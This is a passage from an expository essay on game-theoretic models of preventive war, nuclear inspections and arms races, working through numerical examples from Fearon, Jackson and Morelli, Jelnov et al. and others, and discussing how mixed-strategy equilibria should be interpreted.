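- half of all builders are motivated
- a weapon is worth *g* = 0.2 to a motivated builder and costs the preventer *L* = 0.5
- arming costs 0.1, and being armed is worth 0.4 to a builder under attack
- an attack costs the preventer 0.3 if the builder is armed and 0.1 if it is not

The smallest payment, *g*, that an armed, motivated builder will accept is 0.2. An attack also costs the preventer 0.2 on average if the builder is armed with probability 0.5. In general, the two amounts are equal when that probability is (*g* − *c*<sub>N</sub>)/(*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>N</sub>), where *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>N</sub> are the costs of attacking an armed and an unarmed builder.

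An armed builder and an unarmed one receive the same payment, so arming helps the builder only if the preventer attacks. Arming costs 0.1 and gains the builder 0.4 if there is an attack, so the builder is indifferent when the probability of attack is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The preventer attacks with that probability and otherwise offers 0.2.

The preventer must also prefer paying to doing nothing, which requires a motivated builder to arm at least 80 per cent of the time. For example, a motivated builder could arm 90 per cent of the time and a normal builder 10 per cent, which gives the required average of one half.

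Three quarters of these disputes end in a deal and a quarter in an attack. Half of the attacks are mistaken, and half of the payments go to builders with no weapon to give up.

The appendix gives two conditions for this equilibrium: *g* must lie between *c*<sub>N</sub> and *c*<sub>A</sub>, and it must not exceed *L* times the share of motivated builders. The proof omits a third necessary condition, that the overall probability of arming be at least *g*/*L*. Otherwise the preventer would rather do nothing than pay. The example meets this condition, since the probability of arming is 0.5 and *g*/*L* is 0.4. If *g* were 0.1, the formula would give a zero probability of arming, and the preventer would have no reason to pay.

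As in the model with low and high offers, a more expensive weapon makes conflict more likely. If arming costs 0.2 instead of 0.1, the preventer attacks half the time, because arming is worth the higher cost only if an attack is more likely.

A builder that wants the weapon more can lose the payment altogether. With *g* = 0.4, the preventer would rather attack a motivated builder, or risk that it arms, than buy it off. The motivated builder then always arms, and the normal builder arms half the time. The preventer attacks with probability 0.25 and otherwise offers nothing. Benson and Wen use this difference between builders to explain why the United States offered inducements to North Korea in the 1990s but not to India. They argue that India wanted the weapon more and that its weapons worried the United States less.

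The explanation is plausible, but nobody measured those payoffs independently of the outcomes. North Korea's erratic statements are also treated as a sign of mixing, but this point is weaker because a government that was certain to build could issue the same statements.

### Refusing an inspection with nothing to hide

A preventer may demand that the builder open its sites. In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017), a builder that has not built can prove it by opening, but it loses prestige or military secrets, and only the builder knows how large that loss is. The preventer never attacks a builder that opens. If the builder stays closed, the preventer receives an intelligence report and decides whether to attack. The report can miss a programme or indicate one that does not exist, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's model it can only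 miss one.

The table gives the payoffs in one of the paper's examples, the builder's first.

| | Preventer holds | Preventer strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Builder refrains and stays closed | 0.15, 1 | 0.1, 0.2 |
| Builder builds | 1, 0 | 0, 0.7 |

A builder that opens gets 0.15 minus what it loses by opening, and the preventer gets 1. Nine builders in ten would lose more by opening than the 0.05 they would lose in an attack on an empty site. The tenth would lose only 0.015 by opening. The intelligence report is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a bomb.

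A high-cost builder never opens up, because it would rather be attacked. The low-cost builder never builds in this equilibrium, so it has nothing to hide and opens up. The preventer can therefore infer from a refusal that it faces a high-cost builder. It cannot assume that this builder hasn't built, because a high-cost builder would always build if the preventer never attacked. In equilibrium, the high-cost builder builds 82 per cent of the time.

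A clean report lowers the probability of a bomb only to 53 per cent, the point at which the preventer is indifferent between attacking and holding. The preventer attacks after 37.5 per cent of clean reports. A builder can therefore be attacked even when it refuses inspection for unrelated reasons and the preventer's spies correctly report that it has no bomb. This happens in about 5 per cent of all disputes in the example, and the chance of any attack is 73 per cent.

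The next table applies the paper's formulas to two other levels of accuracy.

| Report is right | Low-cost builder | Closed builder has built | Attack after an alarm | Attack after a clean report | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Opens | 63% | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| 80% | Opens | 82% | 100% | 38% | 73% |
| 95% | Stays closed | 6% | 90% | 0% | 9% |

Both players' behaviour changes abruptly when the report is right about 86 per cent of the time. (The paper gives 82 per cent, but its formula yields 86.) Below that level, more accurate reports lead the builder to build more often, because the preventer trusts clean reports more and a bomb that the report misses is more likely to survive. Above it, the builder seldom builds. Alarms are then so likely to be false that the preventer sometimes ignores them, and the preventer never attacks after a clean report.

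Better intelligence can also reduce the number of inspections. At 95 per cent accuracy, the low-cost builder no longer opens its sites to inspection, since it can rely on the other side's spies to clear it and save the 0.015. A preventer that judged its policy by the number of sites it could inspect would think the policy was working less well.

Both sides gain from more accurate intelligence in this model. A closed builder's expected payoff rises from 0.108 at 60 per cent accuracy to 0.148 at 95 per cent, because the preventer attacks it less often. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that the builder might want to leak information to its enemy. In Debs and Monteiro's two-period model, by contrast, neither side gains until intelligence is good enough to stop building completely.

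These results rest on the assumption that some builders would rather be attacked than inspected. This is more plausible if the attack is a small raid on an isolated plant, the kind the paper is about, than if it is an invasion. Jelnov and colleagues nevertheless apply the model to Saddam Hussein, who refused full cooperation with inspectors in 2003 although he did not have the weapons the United States feared. They also report strong evidence that even at the last moment he did not believe the United States would invade. If so, he misjudged the odds of an attack, whereas players in equilibrium judge them correctly.

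The model also leaves out payment. Opening is the only deal available, and the preventer cannot compensate a builder for what it would lose by accepting. Some of the refusals might disappear if the preventer could pay.

### When the quality of intelligence is secret

Governments rarely tell their rivals how good their spies are. Ma and Biran (2023), in *Attacking a nuclear facility*, change the model so that only the preventer knows how accurate its reports are. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019), in *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption*, fully solve a version in which the builder may also be able to jam the intelligence.

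Leave jamming aside, and keep the payoffs from the last example. Suppose the builder thinks that the preventer's accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 per cent. The solution is then:

- A high-cost builder builds 67 per cent of the time.
- A preventer whose reports are right less than 64 per cent of the time attacks every closed builder, whatever the report.
- A preventer with better intelligence attacks after an alarm and holds after a clean report.

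The preventer no longer randomizes, because it knows how accurate its intelligence is and has a definite best reply. The builder doesn't know the accuracy, so it faces much the same uncertainty as before. A preventer with 80 per cent accuracy now never attacks after a clean report, whereas it would attack after 37.5 per cent of them if the builder knew its accuracy. Only preventers with poor intelligence still attack builders that their intelligence has correctly cleared.

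Secrecy also changes who benefits from better intelligence. The builder responds to its estimate of how accurate the preventer's intelligence is, so an improvement it does not know about cannot deter it. Ma and Biran find that more accurate intelligence does not always benefit the builder, and sometimes does not benefit the preventer either. In the example, raising accuracy from 55 to 60 per cent makes no difference, because the preventer ignores its intelligence reports at both levels.

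But if the builder's estimate is higher, both sides act less aggressively and conflict becomes less likely. A preventer with excellent intelligence therefore has some reason to let the builder know, although proving it may be hard without exposing its sources.

Jamming harms the builder that uses it. In one example from Biran and colleagues, jamming that works half the time raises the probability of building from 67 to 77 per cent but lowers the builder's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.21. The preventer knows about the jamming, so it attacks more readily. Builders are also more willing to accept inspection, because refusing it has become more dangerous. The builder would do better to scrap the jamming equipment if it could prove it had done so.

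### Ambiguity in place of a weapon

In the inspection models discussed so far, suspicion of a weapon attracts an attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study a case where suspicion can prevent one. A small power can refuse inspections and leave a big power unsure whether it has weapons of mass destruction. Some big powers always attack, some never do, and opportunists want to attack an unarmed country but not one that is armed and otherwise normal.

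Suppose, for illustration, that an opportunist would gain 1 by attacking an unarmed country and lose 3 by attacking an armed one. It will not attack a closed country if at least a quarter of closed countries are armed. The unarmed ones get the same protection without paying for a weapon. Ambiguity thus substitutes for weapons, and Baliga and Sjöström conclude that it reduces the incentive to build them.

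It also hides information that could prevent serious mistakes, and it does not always protect the small country. Baliga and Sjöström therefore let the two sides exchange "cheap talk", messages with no direct effect on either side's payoffs. They find that such messages can bring about inspections when inspections are most valuable to the big power. A tough message makes inspections more likely, but it must also raise the risk that the small country arms. Otherwise the big power would always send a tough message, which would then convey no information.

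Jelnov and colleagues reach a different conclusion about ambiguity, which they attribute to what the stronger side wants. Their preventer attacks to destroy a weapon, so it attacks a closed builder more readily when its intelligence is poor. The opportunist attacks only if there is no weapon. Which model applies probably depends on how advanced the programme is. A bomb that is a year from completion gives the stronger side a reason to attack and cannot deter it, while a finished bomb on a missile can deter an attack.

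*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models a country with two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other if it is becoming strong. Staying ambiguous about its strength can be the country's best choice, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. Saddam Hussein may have been in this position, since Jelnov and colleagues suggest that he wanted Iran to believe he had weapons that the United States might attack him for having.

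### One dispute in both orders

The order of events matters even if nothing else about a dispute changes. In the earlier example, the builder can spend 0.1 on arming to raise its war value from 0.1 to 0.3. Here, the two sides can sign a binding deal before it decides whether to arm. If they fail to agree, the builder makes that choice and then receives an offer as before, so a breakdown is worth 0.2 to the builder and 0.7 to the preventer. Both prefer any deal that bans arming and gives the builder between 0.2 and 0.3 of the prize to a breakdown.

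| Cost of arming | Talks first: builder's share | Talks first: war | Arming first: builder arms | Arming first: war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 0.225 | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.19 | 0.205 | 0% | 40% | 38% |

The builder's share in the table assumes an equal split of the surplus. A higher cost of arming lowers that share when the talks come first, and the sides still agree, but it makes war more likely when arming comes first. Before the builder has acted, both sides expect the same results from a breakdown, so one deal can suit them both. After it has acted, the preventer does not know whether the builder is armed, and an armed builder needs a larger share than the preventer has to give an unarmed one.

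Enforcement does not solve this problem. In the example based on Benson and Wen, outsiders verified every disarmament deal, and a quarter of the disputes still ended in an attack.

If the preventer could commit in advance to offering 0.3, the builder would have no reason to arm and there would be no war. The preventer would get 0.7, the same as it expects without the promise, and the builder would get 0.3 instead of 0.2. But once the builder had decided not to arm, the preventer could break its promise, offer 0.1 and keep 0.9, so a builder that doubted the promise would go back to arming in secret.

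## Arms races with many rounds or many levels of arms

In the games so far, one side chose whether to build a single weapon. Real rivals often both arm over many years, and each can respond to the other's new weapons by building more of its own. Mixing still occurs in models with these features, so it is not just an artefact of the two-by-two table. In some of these models, however, it only affects what would happen if a state departed from its expected course.

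### Building as the means of prevention

Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) studies two states that simultaneously choose in every period whether to build one more unit of arms. They see the result and then decide whether to attack. Arms never wear out. In the simplest version, an attacker wins for certain if it has a large enough advantage in arms and loses otherwise, so a state attacks exactly when it would win. Only the building decisions can be mixed, and the weaker state protects itself by building rather than by striking first.

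Suppose a successful attack needs an advantage of 1.5 to 1, and the stronger state has five units of arms against four, written (5,4). Five units are too few to attack with, but six would be enough. This produces a best-reply cycle:

- If the stronger state builds, the weaker should build too, because it is safe at (6,5) but not at (6,4).
- If the weaker state builds, the stronger should save its money, because an extra unit would not let it win.
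- If the stronger state saves its money, the weaker should do the same.
- If the weaker state saves its money, the stronger should build and attack.

Let each state have an income of 1 per period, and let a unit of arms cost *k* = 0.5. Conquest permanently raises the winner's income by β = 0.8 and leaves the loser with nothing. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, an income of 1 in every period has a present value of 10.

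If the stronger state builds and the weaker does not, victory brings an extra 0.8 in every later period, which is worth 7.2 today. The stronger state is therefore indifferent between building and not building when the chance that its rival does not build is 0.5/7.2, or 0.069, so the weaker state must build with probability 0.931.

The weaker state can make itself safe for good by paying 0.5 now. Waiting one period and paying then would save it only 0.05, but if the stronger state builds in the meantime, the weaker loses a future worth 8.55. It is indifferent when the stronger state builds with probability 0.05/8.55, or 0.0058. In general:

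- the stronger state builds with probability *k*(1 − δ)² / [δ − *k*δ(1 − δ)]
- the weaker state builds with probability 1 − *k*(1 − δ)/(δβ)

The value of conquest, β, affects only the weaker state's odds, just as the value of the weapon affected only the preventer's odds in the two-by-two game. War breaks out that period if the stronger state builds and the weaker does not, which happens about once in 2,500 times. In more than 99 per cent of cases, the weaker state eventually catches up without its rival building any further.

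Fearon suggests treating a period as the time a state can build before its rival can notice and respond. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to about two years of undetected building, so the low risk does not depend on especially good intelligence.

A larger lead makes war far more likely. At (5,3) the stronger state could already win, and the weaker can avoid war only if it builds while its rival does not. Both states still mix, but their odds of building are almost reversed. The stronger builds with probability 0.94 and the weaker with 0.07, because the weaker has little reason to spend money on arms when it will probably lose anyway. The chance of war is 99.6 per cent.

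### Why a small lead is not worth buying

At (5,4) the stronger state is indifferent between building and saving its money. Saving is worth 10, so its expected payoff is 10, the same as at (4,4), where neither state builds. A state at (4,4) therefore has no reason to pay 0.5 to take the lead, because its expected payoff at (5,4) is no higher even with the small chance of conquest included.

Later mixing discourages earlier arming because the weaker state responds often enough to remove all the expected profit from a small lead. A state that foresees this does not buy the lead. With these numbers, buying it would be profitable only if the weaker state's chance of then not responding were above about 15 per cent, roughly twice the equilibrium rate.

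A chance to bargain would not change this. Suppose the two states could sign a binding freeze at (5,4) before choosing whether to build. If bargaining broke down, the stronger state would get 10 and the weaker 9.5. Under a freeze, each would get 10 before any payment. The surplus is therefore 0.5, the building cost that the weaker state would avoid. With an equal split, the weaker state would pay the stronger 0.25. Even if the stronger state could demand the whole 0.5, it would receive the money one period after spending 0.5 to gain the lead, so it would still lose slightly by racing.

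If both states start with nothing, they build for certain in each of the first three periods and then stop at (3,3), where one more unit would not give either state a 1.5 to 1 advantage. If either failed to build in any one of the first three periods, the other would attack immediately. The states never mix along this path, but how they would respond to a departure from it helps keep them on it.

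The race reduces each state's payoff by about 1.36 in present value. A binding ban on arms would prevent this entire loss, but Fearon finds that the states cannot sustain a lower level of arms by threatening to resume the race if one of them cheats. A state that cheats may conquer the other before it can retaliate, whereas the victim of cheating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can always retaliate.

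The odds of victory can also change gradually with the balance of arms, instead of jumping at a threshold. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of all arms, two identical states with the payoffs above again build up to (3,3) and stop. They still mix at some unequal levels, including (5,4), although mixing is less common than in the threshold version. If each extra unit improves the odds more sharply, the first stable point can be as high as (6,6). Two states starting from nothing would then rather fight at even odds than pay for six rounds of building, so war is certain and neither side mixes.

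### One expansionist state and one that wants only security

In the examples above, identical states mix only if play has already departed from its expected course. When one state values conquest and the other doesn't, mixing is part of the expected course. Fearon calls the first state "greedy" and the second a security seeker.

The security seeker arms only to prevent an attack, and the expansionist state has no use for weapons if its rival is certain to arm. This creates the same best-reply cycle as at (5,4), so both states mix from the first period until one builds alone or they reach a stable level together. The race ends in peace if only the security seeker builds, and in an attack by the expansionist state if only that state builds.

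The draft gives results for five sets of payoffs in which two units of arms per state are enough for stability. In the first set, income is 1, a unit of arms costs 0.5, conquest is worth 0.8, the discount factor is 0.85, and a state's chance of winning equals its share of all arms. Each later set changes one number from the set before it.

| Change from the row above | Race ends when only the security seeker has armed | War at any point | War if both have built one unit |
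|---|---|---|---|
| First set of payoffs | 98.6% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Discount factor from 0.85 to 0.8 | 97.3% | 0.6% | 9.0% |
| Value of conquest from 0.8 to 0.7 | 97.2% | 1.5% | 45.6% |
| Cost of a unit from 0.5 to 0.4 | 97.8% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Extra arms improve the odds more | 97.8% | 0.4% | 2.7% |

War is unlikely in every row, but it is always more likely once both sides have built than at the start. The security seeker then takes more risks because it would have some chance of surviving an attack.

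Surprisingly, making the expansionist state less keen on conquest raises the total risk of war from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent. An attack with two units against one is then less profitable, so the security seeker can keep its rival indifferent while building less often. When each state has one unit, the security seeker's probability of building drops from 38 to 6 per cent. But if the value of conquest falls slightly further, below about 0.69, one unit each is enough for stability, and war no longer occurs after both states build.

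The table's 45.6 per cent chance of war once both sides have built appears to be too high. The odds when each side has one unit match the payoffs only if the security seeker also profits from conquest, which the model rules out. Solving the indifference conditions again without that profit lowers the figure to 40 per cent and raises the overall chance of war from 1.5 to 1.7 per cent, but the general pattern stays the same.

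A less plausible implication is that the peaceful state should end up at least as well armed as the expansionist one whenever the race ends in peace. Fearon acknowledges that real expansionist governments may build large armies for domestic reasons, even when they don't expect to conquer anyone.

States may also differ in how fast they can build. If the advantage is small, both build for certain at first and begin to mix only later in the race, and the faster state ends up with more weapons. If the advantage is large, the faster state attacks in the first period. An advantage of more than 25 per cent is large enough when conquest is worth 0.8 and the chance of winning equals a state's share of all arms.

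Uncertainty about the other side's aims does not always produce mixing. Suppose each state starts with one unit of arms and both assign the same probability to their rival being expansionist. Expansionist states then build for certain, and security seekers build if that probability is high enough. With a unit cost of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, a probability above about 8 per cent is sufficient. If one state is thought much more likely than the other to be expansionist, mixing occurs again.

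### What the published article changed

The 2011 paper is still an unpublished and partly unfinished draft. It labels its section on building speeds as preliminary and replaces one proof with the word "tedious". It is also inconsistent about (3,2), where the prose allows a small risk of war but in the formal result the weaker state catches up for certain. These problems do not affect the odds given above for (5,4), which follow directly from the payoffs.

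*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) also models two states that arm and may attack in successive periods, but here arms also influence how the states settle other disputes, so they are useful even if no one attacks. The draft found no role for agreements to prevent a build-up, whereas these states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, as long as each remains strong enough to deter an attack. Spending on deterrence makes the existing peace less attractive relative to war, so deterring an attack then requires still more arms.

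Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends this model and argues that making attack easier can improve outcomes under certain conditions. This is at least consistent with the last row of the draft's table, where arms that do more to win a war slightly reduce the risk of war.

### Doves, hawks and deterrents

States choose how much to arm as well as whether to arm. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2009) let two countries choose levels of arms and then decide whether to fight. If the cost of war is moderate, the countries mix over several levels of arms, and war is possible but never certain in any period.

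Each country sees the other's arms before deciding whether to attack, so hidden strength does not cause war here, whereas it did when countries armed before the talks. Jackson and Morelli (2007) explain why peace cannot be certain. If two countries had matching arms and no danger of war, either could save money by arming slightly less, and its rival would still prefer peace. If both kept cutting, one would eventually do better to arm heavily and attack.

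A symmetric equilibrium must include three kinds of arms level. A dove has low arms and is sometimes attacked, while a hawk has high arms and sometimes attacks. A deterrent level is not worth choosing against a weakly armed rival, but it is high enough to discourage some attackers. Two levels alone would not be stable. If high arms were worthwhile against a dove, where they start a war, they would be even more worthwhile against a hawk, where they prevent one, so everyone would choose high arms.

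For a worked case, take some invented numbers:

- income is 1 per period, and the discount factor is 0.5
- low, medium and high arms cost 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in each period
- a war costs each side 0.5, and the winner also takes the loser's income for good
- high arms beat low arms 90 per cent of the time and medium arms 60 per cent of the time
- medium arms beat low arms 65 per cent of the time

The formulas in the 2007 version then give a 25 per cent chance of low arms, 67 per cent of medium arms and 8 per cent of high arms. Every level is worth 1.8 in total. A country with high arms attacks one with low arms, and every other pairing ends in peace, so war breaks out in 4.2 per cent of periods.

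Making high arms more effective can reduce the chance of war, as a stronger incentive to fight did in some earlier games. If high arms always beat low arms, countries choose both levels less often and the chance of war drops to 2.4 per cent. If they kept choosing each level as often as before, high arms would be too attractive, and low arms not attractive enough, for the countries to remain indifferent.

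In this model a country's arms last for only one period. Fearon therefore thinks it is better at describing how many soldiers to employ each year than how many tanks or missiles to accumulate. This may explain much of the difference between this model and Fearon's, in which two identical states can build up to a stable peace. The order of moves also matters. Jackson and Morelli contrast their result with a 1993 model by Robert Powell in which the countries take turns adjusting their arms, use pure strategies and remain at peace.

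### When the sides can settle after arming

Suppose that when a hawk meets a dove, there is some chance that they can sign a binding settlement for that period. The dove pays the hawk just enough to make it willing not to attack. Neither country knows when it arms whether a settlement will be possible. The same invented numbers give these results:

| Chance that a settlement is possible | Low arms | Medium arms | High arms | Hawk meets dove | War |
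|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 66.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 65% | 10% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

The payment is 0.4, which leaves the hawk no better off than if it attacked. The payment helps the dove, because giving up 0.4 is much better than fighting a war it would probably lose. So hawks must become more common, or low arms would be more attractive than medium arms.

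Settlements thus prevent some wars but create more confrontations. When no settlement turns out to be possible, war is more likely than if nobody had expected one (6.3 per cent instead of 4.2). Average spending on arms also rises slightly. Jackson and Morelli prove that this pattern holds until the chance of a settlement reaches a threshold, beyond which other equilibria can appear.

Each country still expects 1.8, because that is the value of always choosing medium arms, and a country that does so never needs to settle. If the two countries could sign a binding treaty beforehand to keep low arms for good, each would get 2, so the surplus would be 0.4 in every row of the table. Better prospects of settling later would not increase this surplus or change how the countries would divide it.

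Jackson and Morelli compare these predictions with the Correlates of War data on armed conflict between 1816 and 2000. Over that period, disputes per country became more frequent, countries came to differ more in the share of their population under arms, and wars per country became somewhat rarer. All three trends are consistent with a growing chance of settlement. But the fall in wars is statistically weak, and the number of countries, the technology of war and much else also changed. A bigger problem is that negotiated settlements became less common. Jackson and Morelli suggest that countries may still have stopped expecting an attack without signing an agreement, but this is not tested in the data.

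## Whether an indifferent player has reason to randomise

In a mixed-strategy equilibrium a player is indifferent between its choices, so it gains nothing by using the equilibrium odds. In the two-by-two example, the preventer expects −6 from either choice when the builder uses its equilibrium odds. The preventer's 0.8 probability of striking serves only to keep the builder indifferent, which the preventer has no interest in doing. The builder has no better reason to build with probability 0.3, so it is unclear why anyone should base the terms of a treaty on these odds.

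A cautious player has no reason to randomise either. In a zero-sum game, the right mixture protects a player whatever the opponent does, but in this game mixing adds risk. A preventer that strikes with probability 0.8 expects −8.8 if the builder builds for certain, whereas striking for certain guarantees it at least −6. A builder that builds with probability 0.3 expects −5.6 if the preventer strikes for certain, but would get −5 by refraining.

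### Deliberate randomizing and the fear of discovery

People do sometimes randomize on purpose. In their lecture notes *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2001), Osborne and Rubinstein mention bluffing in poker and random tax audits. They doubt that such cases support the equilibrium, because people who randomize deliberately usually want to influence someone else. A tax authority would like taxpayers to know its audit odds, and it is not indifferent between different odds. It is more like the preventer that announces its odds in advance than one that makes a hidden choice.

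An older idea is that mixing conceals a player's plans. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines this idea with private information by assuming that each player sees some chance that its opponent will discover its mixed strategy. Almost every player then has a strictly best choice, and the overall pattern of play can approximate the ordinary equilibrium.

In the example, a builder that discovered the preventer's odds would respond as it does to announced odds, so the preventer would again do best with odds just above 0.8. Even a tiny chance of discovery gives an otherwise indifferent preventer a reason to choose odds close to that figure. A builder that fears its own odds will be discovered does best with odds just under 0.3, the highest at which the preventer would still hold.

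This argument works only if the opponent learns the odds but not the decision. A spy in a cabinet office seems more likely to learn the decision. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the builder learns the preventer's decision before making its own. Holding is then more dangerous, because a builder that learns of it will certainly build. The preventer is indifferent only if an uninformed builder builds with probability 0.22 instead of 0.3. This kind of leak changes the equilibrium odds but gives neither player a reason to keep to them.

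### Small private differences in payoffs

John Harsanyi proposed in 1973 that players need not randomize. In his model, each side's payoffs vary slightly with things that only it knows, such as how a strike would affect a shaky coalition. Each side therefore almost always has one best choice, but that choice looks random to a rival that cannot see these variations. Theorists call this purification because pure strategies replace mixed ones. For almost all simultaneous-move games, if the variations are small and independent, some pure-strategy equilibrium produces nearly the same odds as the original mixed one.

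Suppose that the preventer's cost of striking is equally likely to be anywhere from 5.5 to 6.5, and the builder's cost of building anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. Each side knows only its own cost. The preventer strikes if its cost is below 20*p*, and the builder builds if its cost is below 10(1 − *s*). This gives two equations:

- *s* = 20*p* − 5.5
- *p* = 10(1 − *s*) − 1.5

The solution is *p* = 0.32 and *s* = 0.82. The builder builds if its cost is below 1.82, and the preventer strikes if its cost is below 6.32. The next table shows each side's average payoff, before it learns its own cost, for different amounts of private variation.

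| Costs vary by up to | Builds | Strikes | Builder's payoff | Preventer's payoff | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −4 | −6 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −4.01 | −6.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.82 | −4.04 | −5.98 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.85 | −3.98 | −5.96 | 0.99 |

The payment for restraint hardly changes, even when private variation noticeably changes the odds of building. The deal is also fairly safe if each side already knows its own cost during the talks. When costs vary by up to 0.5, no builder expects more than −3.78 if talks break down, and no preventer expects to lose less than 5.5. Every possible pair therefore prefers a payment of 1 to a breakdown, provided that refusing the payment would not change what the other side believes.

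*Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* shows that a suitable pure strategy can replace a mixed one with almost no effect on anyone's expected payoff, whatever the other players do. The result holds under fairly weak conditions on what the players observe.

Osborne and Rubinstein criticize the version of this idea in which players act on private information unrelated to their payoffs. People usually give reasons for their choices, so it is hard to believe that a deliberate decision depends on something irrelevant. Harsanyi's version largely escapes this criticism because his variations affect payoffs, however slightly.

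Their other, stronger objection is that if a manager's decisions depend on his breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could alter how often he makes each choice and upset everyone's expectations. The example has the same weakness. A secret fall of 0.05 in all the builder's possible costs raises the probability of building from 0.30 to 0.80 when costs vary by up to 0.05, but only from 0.37 to 0.38 when they vary by up to 2. The smallest variations reproduce the textbook odds most closely, but they also make the odds most sensitive to a secret change in costs.

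The calculation above also requires the two governments' costs to be independent. If one regional crisis changed both, each government could infer something about its rival from its own situation, and the calculation would no longer apply.

Purification is also less secure in long rivalries. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* examines mixed strategies that depend only on the previous period. Once players have small private variations in their payoffs, then for almost any distribution of those variations, no equilibrium with equally short memories comes close to these strategies. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, extend Harsanyi's method to games with several stages and use it to ask what a player should infer from a move it had thought impossible. The same question arises when a builder makes an unexpected demand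 in talks.

### Odds as beliefs

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat the odds as each player's beliefs about what the other will do. The builder makes a definite choice, and 0.3 is the probability the preventer assigns to building, while 0.8 is the probability the builder assigns to a strike. They prove that in a two-player game these beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both sides' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes. Neither has to know that the other knows these things.

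Because of the best-reply cycle, neither player can be certain what the other will do. The preventer therefore thinks that the builder may build or may refrain. It knows that the builder is rational, so both choices must be best replies to what the builder expects, which is possible only if the builder expects a strike with probability 0.8. By the same reasoning, the preventer must expect the builder to build with probability 0.3.

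This interpretation answers the objection completely, since neither player has to randomise, but it predicts very little. As Osborne and Rubinstein note, it implies only that each player chooses a best reply to the equilibrium beliefs. In the example, both choices are best replies for each side, so any of the four outcomes is possible.

The 56 per cent chance of a mistaken strike also becomes the product of two beliefs, the builder's about the preventer and the preventer's about the builder. Neither government would assign that probability to a mistaken strike, because each knows its own choice. A third government that shared both beliefs but knew neither choice could reasonably use it as an estimate.

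Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, is less troubled by weak predictions because he regards game theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not as an attempt to predict behaviour. He also argues that an equilibrium strategy describes both a plan and the considerations that make it optimal. On this view, the 0.8 is part of a builder's justification for whichever choice it makes.

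A harder problem is how each side could know what the other believes. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car. She knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain and what those statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. Aumann and Brandenburger say they do not want to make too much of this story. Two governments in a first nuclear crisis have no such statistics.

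The players might instead work out each other's beliefs by reasoning. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* defends this approach against Kadane and Larkey, who reject the use of game theory's solution concepts. It argues that Kadane and Larkey discard the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, and that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality. This seems right up to a point. A preventer that thinks about the builder's incentives has good reason not to assume that the builder will certainly refrain. But if it is unsure of the builder's payoffs or beliefs, reasoning alone is unlikely to lead it to a probability of exactly 0.3.

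Whether the two sides reach a deal depends on these beliefs. Suppose the builder thinks the chance of a strike is only 0.2, and the preventer thinks the chance of building is only 0.2. The builder plans to build and expects a payoff of 5, while the preventer plans to hold and expects −4. The talks fail because the builder wants more than 5 for refraining and the preventer will pay no more than 4. The builder then builds, and the preventer holds and loses 20. If each side had known what the other believed, at least one would have changed its plan.

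### Odds as frequencies

The odds can also describe behaviour across many disputes. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine large populations whose members meet at random. In the example, 30% of builders would always build and 80% of preventers would always strike. No individual randomises, and none could do better on average by changing its habit. Osborne and Rubinstein say this interpretation could even fit animals or flowers, which inherit their behaviour.

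They also point out that it needs an explanation of why the populations stay at these frequencies rather than others. If each population keeps switching to the best reply to what the other did last, the frequencies could cycle around the equilibrium without ever settling there.

The interpretation leaves the earlier deal at 1 only if neither side knows which action the other always takes. That condition suits speeding drivers, who rarely know which police officer is on duty, better than governments, which study each other's records closely. If the builder knows that its rival always strikes, it will refrain, and the breakdown payoffs are −5 and −6. An equal split then gives the builder 0.5. If it knows that its rival always holds, it will build, the breakdown payoffs are 8 and −20, and an equal split gives the builder 14.

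### Aumann and Maschler's challenge

Another possibility is to ignore the equilibrium and play safe. A maximin strategy is the one whose worst possible result is as good as it can be. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, gives a game strategically equivalent to one that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed in 1972:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Bottom | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

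In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability ¾, the column player chooses Left with probability ½, and their expected payoffs are 3 and 4. The row player can guarantee the same expected payoff by choosing Top with probability ½, and the column player can do so by choosing Left with probability ¼. Their equilibrium strategies don't guarantee these payoffs. If the column player chose Right for certain, the row player's equilibrium strategy would give an expected payoff of only 2.

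If the equilibrium gives a player no more than they can guarantee themselves, they seem to have little reason to rely on the opponent to play the equilibrium strategy. According to Ismail, Harsanyi held in 1966 that players should use their maximin strategies in such games. Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend, but thought maximin strategies seemed preferable.

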